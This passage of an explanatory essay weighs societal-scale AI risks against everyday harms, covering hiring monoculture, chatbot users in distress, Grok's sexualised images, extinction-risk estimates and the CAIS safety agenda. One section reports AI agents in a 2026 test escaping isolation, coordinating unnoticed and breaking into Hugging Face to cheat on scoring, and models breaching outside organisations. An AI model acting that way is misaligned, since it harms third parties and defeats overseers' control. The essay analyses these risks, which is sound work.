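The error rate and the total number of errors are the same in both columns, so an audit of any single employer would find no difference between them. But the shared model concentrates all the errors on 100,000 people, who have nowhere else to apply, while most of the others do better than before. If even one of the ten employers makes its errors independently, the expected number of people rejected everywhere falls from 100,000 to 10,000.

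When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease could destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers who all use the same algorithm may collectively make worse choices, even if it is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement, because they lose the benefit of independent opinions. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) focused on the applicants, and found that even different models can fail the same people if they share components in training.

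Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that the danger of exclusion is overstated. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. For example, two firms might each hire one of three candidates, with one firm choosing first. If both use the same ranking, the first firm's runner-up gets the second job. Across all possible rankings, each candidate ends up jobless a third of the time, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

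This is a good objection to the example above, which assumes that an employer who wrongly rejects someone hires fewer people. It probably has less force in lending, where banks can approve more loans if more applicants pass. A constant number of unemployed people also doesn't mean that the same people are unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture could make a whole racial group more likely to be shut out if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. Under other assumptions the risk is the same or lower, and they think a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the type of hiring market it models.

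### Evidence from real hiring models

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and compares their play with that of the employer's current staff. Its models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. The researchers count a negative recommendation as a rejection because employers with thousands of applications rarely look at the ones a model has turned down.

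Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, a higher rate than chance predicts. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 applications were sent to 108 large US firms. The outcomes there closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The researchers then calculated how the pymetrics models would have scored every applicant for every position, and found that each person would have been recommended by at least one model. But to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would need to submit 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

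The data also show that overall rates can hide discrimination in individual positions. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9. US regulators generally look for discrimination when this ratio falls below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant, so pymetrics passed overall. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, nearly 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

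The study doesn't establish how many of the rejections were mistaken, because the researchers didn't test whether the games predict performance at work. Most people in the data also applied only once. So there is good evidence that real hiring models produce correlated rejections, but the worked example's extreme case, where one person in ten is wrongly shut out, remains hypothetical.

Employers that use language models may not avoid the problem by choosing different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these models tend to make the same mistakes, and simulated hiring markets in which employers used anything from a single shared model to a random mix. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) studies whether these overlapping biases exclude some groups more than others, and predicts new patterns of exclusion rather than a continuation of old ones.

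Whether correlated rejection harms society as a whole depends on what happens to the rejected applicants next. In another story, Critch and Russell imagine an algorithm that predicts who is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants, so innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm and investigate the unemployed more often. The new arrests feed back into the algorithm's predictions, making it even harder for the same people to find jobs.

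This is one way racism, misinformation or election interference could be a risk factor for society, as Critch and Russell claim. A patient may live with high blood pressure for decades, for example, but it makes a stroke more likely. The pymetrics study supports the first step in such a cycle, repeated rejection, but provides no evidence about the later steps.

### Chatbot users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people, some of whom may be in both groups.

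These people were exposed to ChatGPT's replies while they were in distress, but we can't infer that ChatGPT caused the distress or made it worse. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal for unrelated reasons, and some of them may turn to a chatbot for help. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the same difficulty with loneliness. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may be using it because of the isolation, or both may be true. The paper also mentions studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions.

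To measure the harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT. If its replies made things worse for 1% of the 1.2 million and better for 2%, it would have harmed 12,000 people in a week and helped 24,000. OpenAI's figures are equally compatible with 24,000 harmed and 12,000 helped.

Harm to a single user can also build up in a way that counting bad replies would miss. Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and acceptable, but over many conversations the replies could make the person less willing to consider other explanations. The harm in this example is still to one person.

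To become a harm to society, individual harm would have to spread or weaken something that people share. Critch and Russell imagine an advice chatbot, used by more than half of people in their twenties, that often tells them to distance themselves from whatever is causing them stress. Its developers tested it on individuals, almost none of whom regretted using it. But when groups of friends all receive the same advice, they take it more seriously, and many leave their jobs or universities together. OpenAI's figures contain no sign of such an effect. So far, they show that a very large number of people are in individual danger, but how much harm the system has caused is unknown.

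### Sexualised images made with Grok

The AI system's contribution is easier to identify in the case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly. In January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

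The group extrapolated the estimate from a sample of 20,000 images and didn't examine the users' requests, so the estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented ones. One person can also appear in many images, so we can't convert the estimate into a number of victims. Anyone with a public photograph on X was at risk, but the people directly harmed were those Grok depicted without their consent. The users who requested the images share the blame, but Grok produced them, so there is much less doubt about its part in the harm than about ChatGPT's effect on a suicidal user.

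Three million images in 11 days may be widespread enough to count as societal-scale under Critch and Russell's definition. But the direct damage is many individual harms with a common cause. The harm would go beyond the sum of these if, for example, many women stopped posting pictures or left public debate to avoid being targets. This is quite plausible, but we can't tell from the number of images whether it happened.

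### If every widespread harm counts

If a harm counted as societal whenever enough people suffered it, the category would exclude too little to help a research group decide what to work on. In a product with 800 million users, a fault that affects one user in a thousand affects 800,000 people. By that standard, almost any defect in a popular AI system would be a societal-scale risk, along with engineered pandemics and loss of control.

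Uuk and colleagues list their 13 categories of systemic risk alphabetically, so discrimination and pollution appear alongside weapons and loss of control. They chose not to rank the categories because their relative importance may vary with context and over time. That is reasonable for a literature survey, but a funder with a limited budget has to choose which risks to prioritize.

A stricter definition could include widespread harms only if they make further harm more likely or recovery harder. Kasirzadeh similarly narrows her hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks, and accepts that not every social risk could contribute to an existential catastrophe. The loss of any shared way to check the news would probably qualify, since people need one to respond to other crises. Biased hiring would qualify if it led to a cycle like the one in Critch and Russell's story. The ChatGPT and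 Grok cases wouldn't qualify without evidence of wider effects, although the harm to individuals could still be serious enough to deserve urgent work.

The stricter definition is hard to apply because evidence of such interactions is scarce. Li and colleagues explain that gradual harms often leave no single event to investigate, have several possible causes, and take a long time to measure. Researchers who insist on proof will exclude some harms only because they are hard to study, but if they accept any plausible story, they will again include nearly everything. They could instead ask for a specific mechanism and a way to measure at least one step of it, as Bommasani and colleagues did when they compared repeated rejections with the number expected by chance.

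## The argument for working on societal-scale risk first

Even if researchers accept only risks with a specific mechanism and a step they can measure, they will have more risks to study than people to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, advise AI researchers on how to choose. They write about existential risk, but much of their reasoning also applies to other societal-scale risks. It amounts to an argument with four premises:

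1. The possible harm is vastly larger than the everyday harm AI does, or nobody could reverse it.
2. The probability of this harm is not negligible.
3. The work is neglected, because companies have commercial reasons to fix the everyday faults that customers notice and weaker reasons to prevent rare disasters.
4. Technical work done now can lower the risk.

The conclusion is that one more researcher does more good by working on societal-scale risk than by working on everyday harms.

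Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend comparing problems by "importance, neglectedness, and tractability on the margin". Importance is how much risk substantial progress would remove. Neglectedness is how little others have explored the problem, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring. "On the margin" means counting only what the next person would add to existing work.

The conclusion is therefore about what the next researcher should study, not the worth of anyone else's work. If thousands of people were studying engineered pandemics and three were studying biased lending, the same reasoning might well favor lending. The conclusion also depends on the researcher's expertise, since an expert in discrimination law would probably achieve little in computer security.

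### A worked example

Here is the argument with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that would kill 10 million people. Multiplying the two gives 100,000 expected deaths, which is the average number of deaths we would see if we could run history many times. A researcher can either join a project that makes the event slightly less likely or join one that is certain to save 10 lives. The better choice depends on how much "slightly" is:

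| Cut in the 1% risk | Expected lives saved | Compared with saving 10 for certain |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a thousand | 100 | Ten times better |
| One part in ten thousand | 10 | Equal |
| One part in a million | 0.1 | A hundred times worse |

The ranking flips if the work reduces the societal-scale risk by only one part in ten thousand, from 1% to 0.9999%, a change far too small for anyone to observe. So the other project may still be the better choice, even though the event can be thousands of times worse than anything that project deals with.

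We can also estimate one researcher's impact from that of the whole field. Suppose 10,000 researchers would together cut the risk by a tenth, saving 10,000 expected lives. That averages one life each, fewer than the project that saves 10. The next researcher may do worse than average if the others have already taken the most promising problems. But if the event would kill a billion people, the average rises to 100 lives each, and working on the risk again saves more than the project.

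The example counts only deaths. To include a wrongly rejected job application or a fake intimate image, we would have to decide how many of them are as bad as one death, and people disagree about this. Leaving these harms out makes the everyday project look worse than it is.

### Very large harms and very small probabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika support the first premise with a formula from risk analysis. The risk from a hazard depends on how severe and common the hazard is, how exposed people are to it, and how vulnerable they are. The owner of a chemical plant, for example, can lower the risk by using safer chemicals, building away from towns, or giving workers protective clothing. An extended version of the formula divides the result by people's ability to cope afterwards. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system. Since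 an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, they conclude that its risk is "limitlessly great".

Taken literally, the formula divides by zero and makes every existential risk infinite, even one with a one-in-a-trillion chance, so we can't use it to choose between two of them.

Engineers measure reliability in "nines". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In general, a success probability *p* gives −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines. For most products, another nine eventually isn't worth the cost. But if humanity faced a constant 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, it would survive for 100 years on average. One more nine would lower the yearly chance to 0.1% and raise the average to 1,000 years, and another would raise it to 10,000. The benefit of each nine keeps growing because the system can't be repaired after it fails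 once.

This reasoning applies only to existential risk. A society can recover from a pandemic that kills 10 million people, so for most societal-scale risks the size of the harm alone has to justify the first premise.

A well-known problem with multiplying huge harms by their probabilities is that tiny probabilities can dominate every choice. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which makes almost any chance of preventing it outweigh almost any certain benefit. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. By the same logic, governments would have to put every extinction risk, however far-fetched, ahead of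 everything else.

People who work on AI risk can reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities, because they think the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%. Almost everyone would act on a 1% chance of dying in a particular aeroplane. This is a good answer for AI risk as a whole, but a weaker one for a single person's project. In the example above, a project that cuts a 1% risk by one part in a thousand has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the event, and otherwise saves nobody.

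Acting on such a small chance isn't odd. People vote in national elections although a single vote hardly ever decides one. A person who doesn't trust such small numbers could judge the field as a whole instead. Together, the 10,000 researchers who cut the risk by a tenth have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the event, and a government might reasonably pay for that. This justifies having the field but leaves open whether one more person should join it.

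### Are the probabilities more than guesses?

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika cited estimates of existential risk from AI "in the single digits over the next century", meaning below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify such numbers well enough to base public policy on them. They consider three ways a forecaster could try to justify them.

One way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine from substitutes such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as size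 increases. No similar theory exists for technological progress and politics. The remaining method is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor show why we can't judge forecasts of rare events by the forecaster's track record, as we normally would. If one forecaster always gave the true probability, and another did the same but never went below 1%, even when the truth was one in a million, the second would wildly exaggerate rare risks. Yet under a common scoring rule, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each, more than anyone has made, before we could expect the better forecaster to score higher.

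Their main evidence of disagreement is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of forecasting events such as elections and wars, put it at 0.38%.

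The superforecasters' and experts' medians differ by a factor of eight, which is probably much smaller than our uncertainty about what a single project achieves. If extinction means about 8 billion deaths, the superforecasters' median implies about 30 million expected deaths and the experts' median implies 240 million. A project that cut the risk by one part in a million would save about 30 or 240 expected lives, which is more than the project that saves 10 on either estimate. If it cut the risk by one part in ten million, it would save 3 or 24, and the choice between the projects would depend on which median we used.

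Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If the estimates are merely unreliable, they could be wrong in either direction. A reader commenting on the essay made this point against its claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, since that claim is also a confident prediction about an uncertain future.

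The objection concerns governments, which have to justify burdensome restrictions to people who disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A graduate student choosing a topic doesn't need the public's agreement and may act on a rough guess. A public research agency's position is closer to a government's. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help under a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible, and a research agency could choose projects the same way.

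### What 1,580 researchers think

The largest recent set of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at the main AI conferences since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024, but the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

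In one question, researchers asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When they combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled from 5% a year earlier, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2%. The increase in the median is probably real but smaller than the doubling suggests, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a modest change of opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

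The mean is well above the median because some people gave very high answers. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. A person who trusts all ten equally should use 9.9% in an expected-value calculation, although nine of them think the risk is far lower. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for an AI forecasting contest, Bates warns that means can mislead when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and thinks the true figure is more likely than not below 3%.

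There are several reasons to be careful with the survey:

- *Extinction is only part of the question.* A respondent who expects people to survive but lose all power permanently would also give a high number. We therefore can't multiply 10% by 8 billion to get expected deaths.
- *Most people didn't reply.* Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. If many sceptics did the same, the average is too high.
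- *Wording can matter a great deal.* In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.
- *Company researchers are probably underrepresented*, because the leading AI companies publish less at these venues than they used to.

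Even if everyone who didn't reply would have put the risk at zero, though, the average over everyone invited would still be more than 1%. The extinction question also seems less sensitive to wording than the question about dates. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 survey, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction varied between 38% and 51% depending on the wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace thinks misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

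Selection can have a far larger effect in a small group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

Researchers may also rarely think about extinction until they are asked about it in a survey. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed thousands of answers that AI researchers wrote in their own words, and found mostly more immediate social concerns. Both results can be right, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance when asked and still worry more about misinformation from day to day. But it's hard to see how someone who really believed the 10% could leave extinction off a list of their concerns.

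The survey is good evidence that concern about catastrophe is common among published AI researchers, most of whom have no company affiliation, as Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents put the probability at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Still, the second premise requires only that the probability isn't negligible, and most of these answers satisfy it.

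In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This suggests that the concern has lasted, but researchers may want a slowdown for many reasons, including job losses, so we can't convert the result into a probability of extinction.

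Some of the highest estimates come from people who work or have worked at the leading companies. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's concern and gave a figure of his own. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Hubinger's figure beside two others, and the conditions differ so much that the three numbers can't be compared directly:

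| Who | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction from AI | Within ten years | More than 10% |
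| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction from AI | No date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction from AI | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% (reported) |

These people know the newest systems better than almost anyone, but they are a small and self-selected group. Superforecasters and survey respondents gave their answers two to four years earlier, so part of the difference may come from events in between.

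### The intrusions of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test so they could cheat.

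The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know this was happening, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

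The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) connects the Hugging Face attack with an old fear that a system will do something dangerous or illegal while pursuing a goal people gave it. The incident is good evidence for that fear, because pursuing the narrow goal of a better score led the agents to attack a real company. This is reward hacking, but it happened outside the test and involved hundreds of agents.

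It's much harder to say what the attack implies about extinction. Suppose extinction requires three steps: AI agents act outside human control, people fail to regain control, and the agents then kill everyone. Someone who gave these steps probabilities of 50%, 10% and 10% would have put the chance of extinction at 0.5%. The summer's events could raise the first probability to nearly 100%, which would raise the chance of extinction to about 1%. For someone who had given the first step a probability of 0.1%, the chance of extinction would rise about a thousandfold, from 0.001% to about 1%. The same evidence should therefore change the minds of sceptics much more than those of people who already expected such incidents.

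The incidents provide less evidence about the other two steps. People regained control and could investigate afterwards, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents aimed to hurt anyone. But hundreds of agents coordinated without the staff in charge noticing, which is a reason to be less confident that people would regain control from more capable systems. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. The incidents make his worry easier to understand, but they don't show whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

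### Is the work still neglected?

The third premise is that companies have too little incentive to prevent disasters that would cost the world more than the company is worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. If a safeguard could remove the risk for $3 billion a year, it would be worth the money for the world, but the company would spend more on it than it saved. By contrast, a company will pay to fix a chatbot that gives customers the wrong refund policy, because the mistake loses it business straight away.

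Competition adds to the problem. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety accused developers of skimping on safety in a race for profit and power. It quoted a Microsoft executive who wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. It also estimated that only 2% of AI research was relevant to safety.

That figure is three years old, and safety funding and staffing have grown since. If the easiest discoveries are made first, growth makes each newcomer less useful. Suppose a newcomer's effect is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field. If the field grows tenfold, a project that would have cut the risk by one part in a thousand cuts it by only one part in ten thousand, the level at which the advantage disappears in the worked example.

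The growth of the field doesn't show that there is now enough safety research, because the problem may have grown too. Companies have also spent far more on making AI systems more capable, so safety research could grow tenfold and still fall behind. According to Alexander, 72% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, but they answered in 2024, and the survey doesn't show how much more work would be enough.

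A different objection is that companies already have commercial reasons to keep AI systems under control. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies make their systems more controllable and reliable as a normal part of product development. An agent that cheats on its tests may also cheat a customer, who will then stop paying for it. The commercial incentive became stronger after the summer of 2026. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics, quoted by Insider.gr, described safety as an increasingly direct constraint on developing leading models. A company that has to delay a product until its agents are under control has a strong incentive to solve the problem.

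The premise is more convincing for some risks than for others. Companies will probably pay to stop their agents from breaking out of tests. They have less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that someone starts with their model's help, because most of the people harmed would not be their customers.

The same is true of many everyday harms. A rejected job applicant isn't the customer of the company that sold the hiring model, and neither are most of the women in Grok's sexualised images. Hendrycks and Mazeika say a problem is likely to be neglected if it concerns values that markets tend to overlook, such as equality. By their own test, some research on bias may be as neglected as research on catastrophe. The premise that companies fix the faults their customers notice is right, but customers never see many everyday harms.

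### Can research now make future systems safer?

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for the fourth premise by pointing out that people save for retirement without knowing what the world will be like in forty years. Similarly, researchers can make safeguards cheaper now so that later developers are more willing to use them. They can also have methods ready for a crisis, when governments and companies may suddenly want solutions and take whatever is available.

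Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that safety is hard to add late. The designers of the early internet protocols gave little thought to security, and this still causes problems for users. The paper also cites an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The report dates from 1984 and is about buying aircraft, so the exact figure may not apply to AI. The general point is plausible, although developers replace AI models much faster than air forces replace aircraft and so get more chances to correct early mistakes.

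A more serious difficulty is that researchers who work on future systems get poor feedback. A team that corrects a biased face-recognition program can check whether it succeeded by measuring the error rates again next month. But researchers who want to prevent a superintelligent machine from deceiving people have to test their method on a weaker system and hope the result carries over. If it doesn't, they may not find out for years. They could even do harm without noticing, for example by speeding up progress in general capabilities, a danger that Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss at length.

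They recommend choosing problems that researchers can measure now, such as anomaly detection, in which a program detects that an input or a model's behaviour is unusual and warns the operator. Researchers can test it on current systems, and it is already useful, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. The value of such work also depends less on anyone's estimate of extinction risk, which answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

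Researchers get better feedback than they did in 2022, because some of the systems they then had to imagine now exist. A team with a method meant to stop agents from looking for ways to cheat can test it on agents that do this. But such testing works best for failures that happen often. If a system fails in one run out of ten, a hundred tests will show whether a new method helps. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one run out of a million, the team would need about three million runs without a failure, in conditions that resemble real use. Researchers will therefore have the least evidence about whether they have prevented the rarest and worst failures, which are the ones the argument is most concerned with.

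The break-even point in the worked example is hard to use because no one can measure whether a project cuts the risk by one part in a thousand or one part in a million. That difference matters more than most of the disagreement about the risk itself. A researcher can still compare projects, since one with a clear mechanism and a working test is more promising than one with neither, but comparing fields remains a matter of judgement.

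### What we owe to people harmed now

An expected-value calculation adds up benefits without accounting for who caused the harm or who has a right to a remedy. Suppose a city's faulty program wrongly stops benefit payments to 500 families. The city's analysts find that the money needed to fix the program and repay the families would prevent slightly more suffering if spent on pandemic research. Most of us would think the city should repay the families anyway, because it wronged them and can't cancel that debt by doing more good elsewhere.

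Someone who accepts the four premises can agree with this. The city has a duty to repay the families, but a researcher who had nothing to do with the program doesn't share that duty. People who might die in a future catastrophe have moral claims too, even though nobody can name them yet. If a company carelessly releases a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the company wrongs the victims just as the city wronged the families.

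The reply works best for a researcher with no connection to the harm, such as a student choosing a first topic. It is weaker for an AI company or a government. A company whose chatbot harms its users owes them a remedy, even if its engineers would save more expected lives by working on pandemics, so it may have to hire for both. Once it has met its obligations, the company could still use the argument to decide what its next researcher should work on, but it can't use the argument to work out how many people those obligations require.

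## What makes safety research technical

Researchers who separate AI safety from AI ethics consider the kind of work as well as the scale of the risk. Technical safety research has to study or change machine-learning systems themselves. A lawyer who drafts rules for virus laboratories and an engineer who trains a chatbot not to help make a virus both work on societal-scale risk, but most people in the field would call only the engineer's work technical safety research. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also requires the research to make these systems safer without simply making them better at everything.

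### The four-part agenda

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, set out the agenda that CAIS gives researchers as a guide to suitable topics. They divide the technical problems into four areas:

- *Robustness* means that a system keeps working in unusual conditions or under attack. A self-driving car has to recognise a tilted or half-hidden stop sign, and ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. One research task is to build test collections of such rare situations and find out where systems break.
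- *Monitoring* helps people notice dangers in a system. By slipping altered pictures into the training data, an attacker could teach a face-recognition program to open a door for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. The program would otherwise behave normally, so ordinary tests would miss this "backdoor". One task is to build detectors, and to try them out in contests where one side hides backdoors and the other looks for them.
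- *Alignment*, in this agenda, means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. A video site that maximises viewing time may keep people watching long after they have stopped enjoying it. One task is to train its recommendations on users' wellbeing instead, which first requires a way to measure wellbeing.
- *Systemic safety* uses machine learning to protect the setting in which AI systems operate. One task is to build a program that forecasts political events for leaders in a crisis. Researchers could test it on past crises by giving it only information from before each one.

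Several of these tasks would also help with fairness or privacy. Methods that help a system handle unfamiliar inputs might narrow the gaps in accuracy that *Gender Shades* found, although collecting more varied pictures may be simpler. Software that detects intruders on a hospital's computers protects patient records as well as any AI model stored there. Under alignment, Hendrycks and colleagues include fairness among the values that systems should learn.

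They nevertheless treat fairness, privacy and ethics as separate fields, which they "strongly support" but leave out "for purposes of scope". They don't claim that this research is less technical. The scale of the risks seems to explain the choice better, because their definition of machine-learning safety emphasizes long-term risks and rare, extreme ones. In an appendix, they rate the importance of each problem from one to three, and even the lowest rating is for work that reduces the risk of catastrophes. None of the three ratings covers a problem that does moderate harm to many people.

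The paper says little about extinction because, as Hendrycks and a co-author from the Center for AI Safety later explained in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, much of its academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. In a comment for an alignment newsletter, Hendrycks also warned that the safety community would fail to grow if it ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people whose work helps with both near- and long-term safety. The agenda's overlap with everyday problems was probably useful for recruiting such people.

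### The rule against raising general capabilities

General capabilities make a model better at tasks overall, rather than safer at a given level of ability. Suppose a medical chatbot sometimes recommends the wrong dose. Its developer could replace it with a larger model that makes fewer mistakes of every kind, but the larger model might also be better at explaining how to make a toxin. Or the developer could train the existing model to recognise when it is unsure and refer the patient to a doctor. Both changes prevent some wrong doses, but only the second counts as safety research under the rule.

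Hendrycks and Mazeika turned this distinction into questions that researchers can ask about their own projects. One is whether the project advances general goals, such as reasoning, planning, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions. Another is whether it improves safety only along with, or as a result of, other capabilities. A "yes" to either is evidence against the project but isn't conclusive. They think safety researchers don't need to advance capabilities, because rapid progress in machine learning has already given them plenty to work on.

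CAIS requires users of its compute cluster to follow a stricter version of this rule. The cluster has 256 processors, on which safety researchers can run large models for free. The policy as of 14 November 2025 excludes work that improves general capabilities and also "work that improves safety as a consequence of improving general capabilities". Its examples of general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Anyone who uses the cluster for a project outside the approved directions faces suspension. CAIS refers applicants to the 2021 agenda for topics, and considers other topics if applicants can justify the effect on safety.

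The policy doesn't list fairness as out of scope. As of 21 September 2025, CAIS's page about the cluster includes among the supported projects a benchmark, or standard test, that checks GPT models for toxicity, stereotypes and unfairness, as well as robustness and privacy. It won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Covering bias evidently didn't disqualify the project, but because the benchmark is so broad, it doesn't show that CAIS would support a project on fairness alone.

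By that date, CAIS was accepting new outside applicants only if they had a grant for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences, a private funder. Schmidt Sciences had therefore decided that the applicants' work was safety research before CAIS applied its own rule. The cluster is still one of the active projects in CAIS's *Field Building*.

### Measuring whether a safety test tracks capability

To apply the rule, researchers have to know whether a result reflects better safety or just a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure this for benchmarks. The title refers to presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. Most of the team worked at CAIS, and Hendrycks had the idea for the study.

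Their method has three steps:

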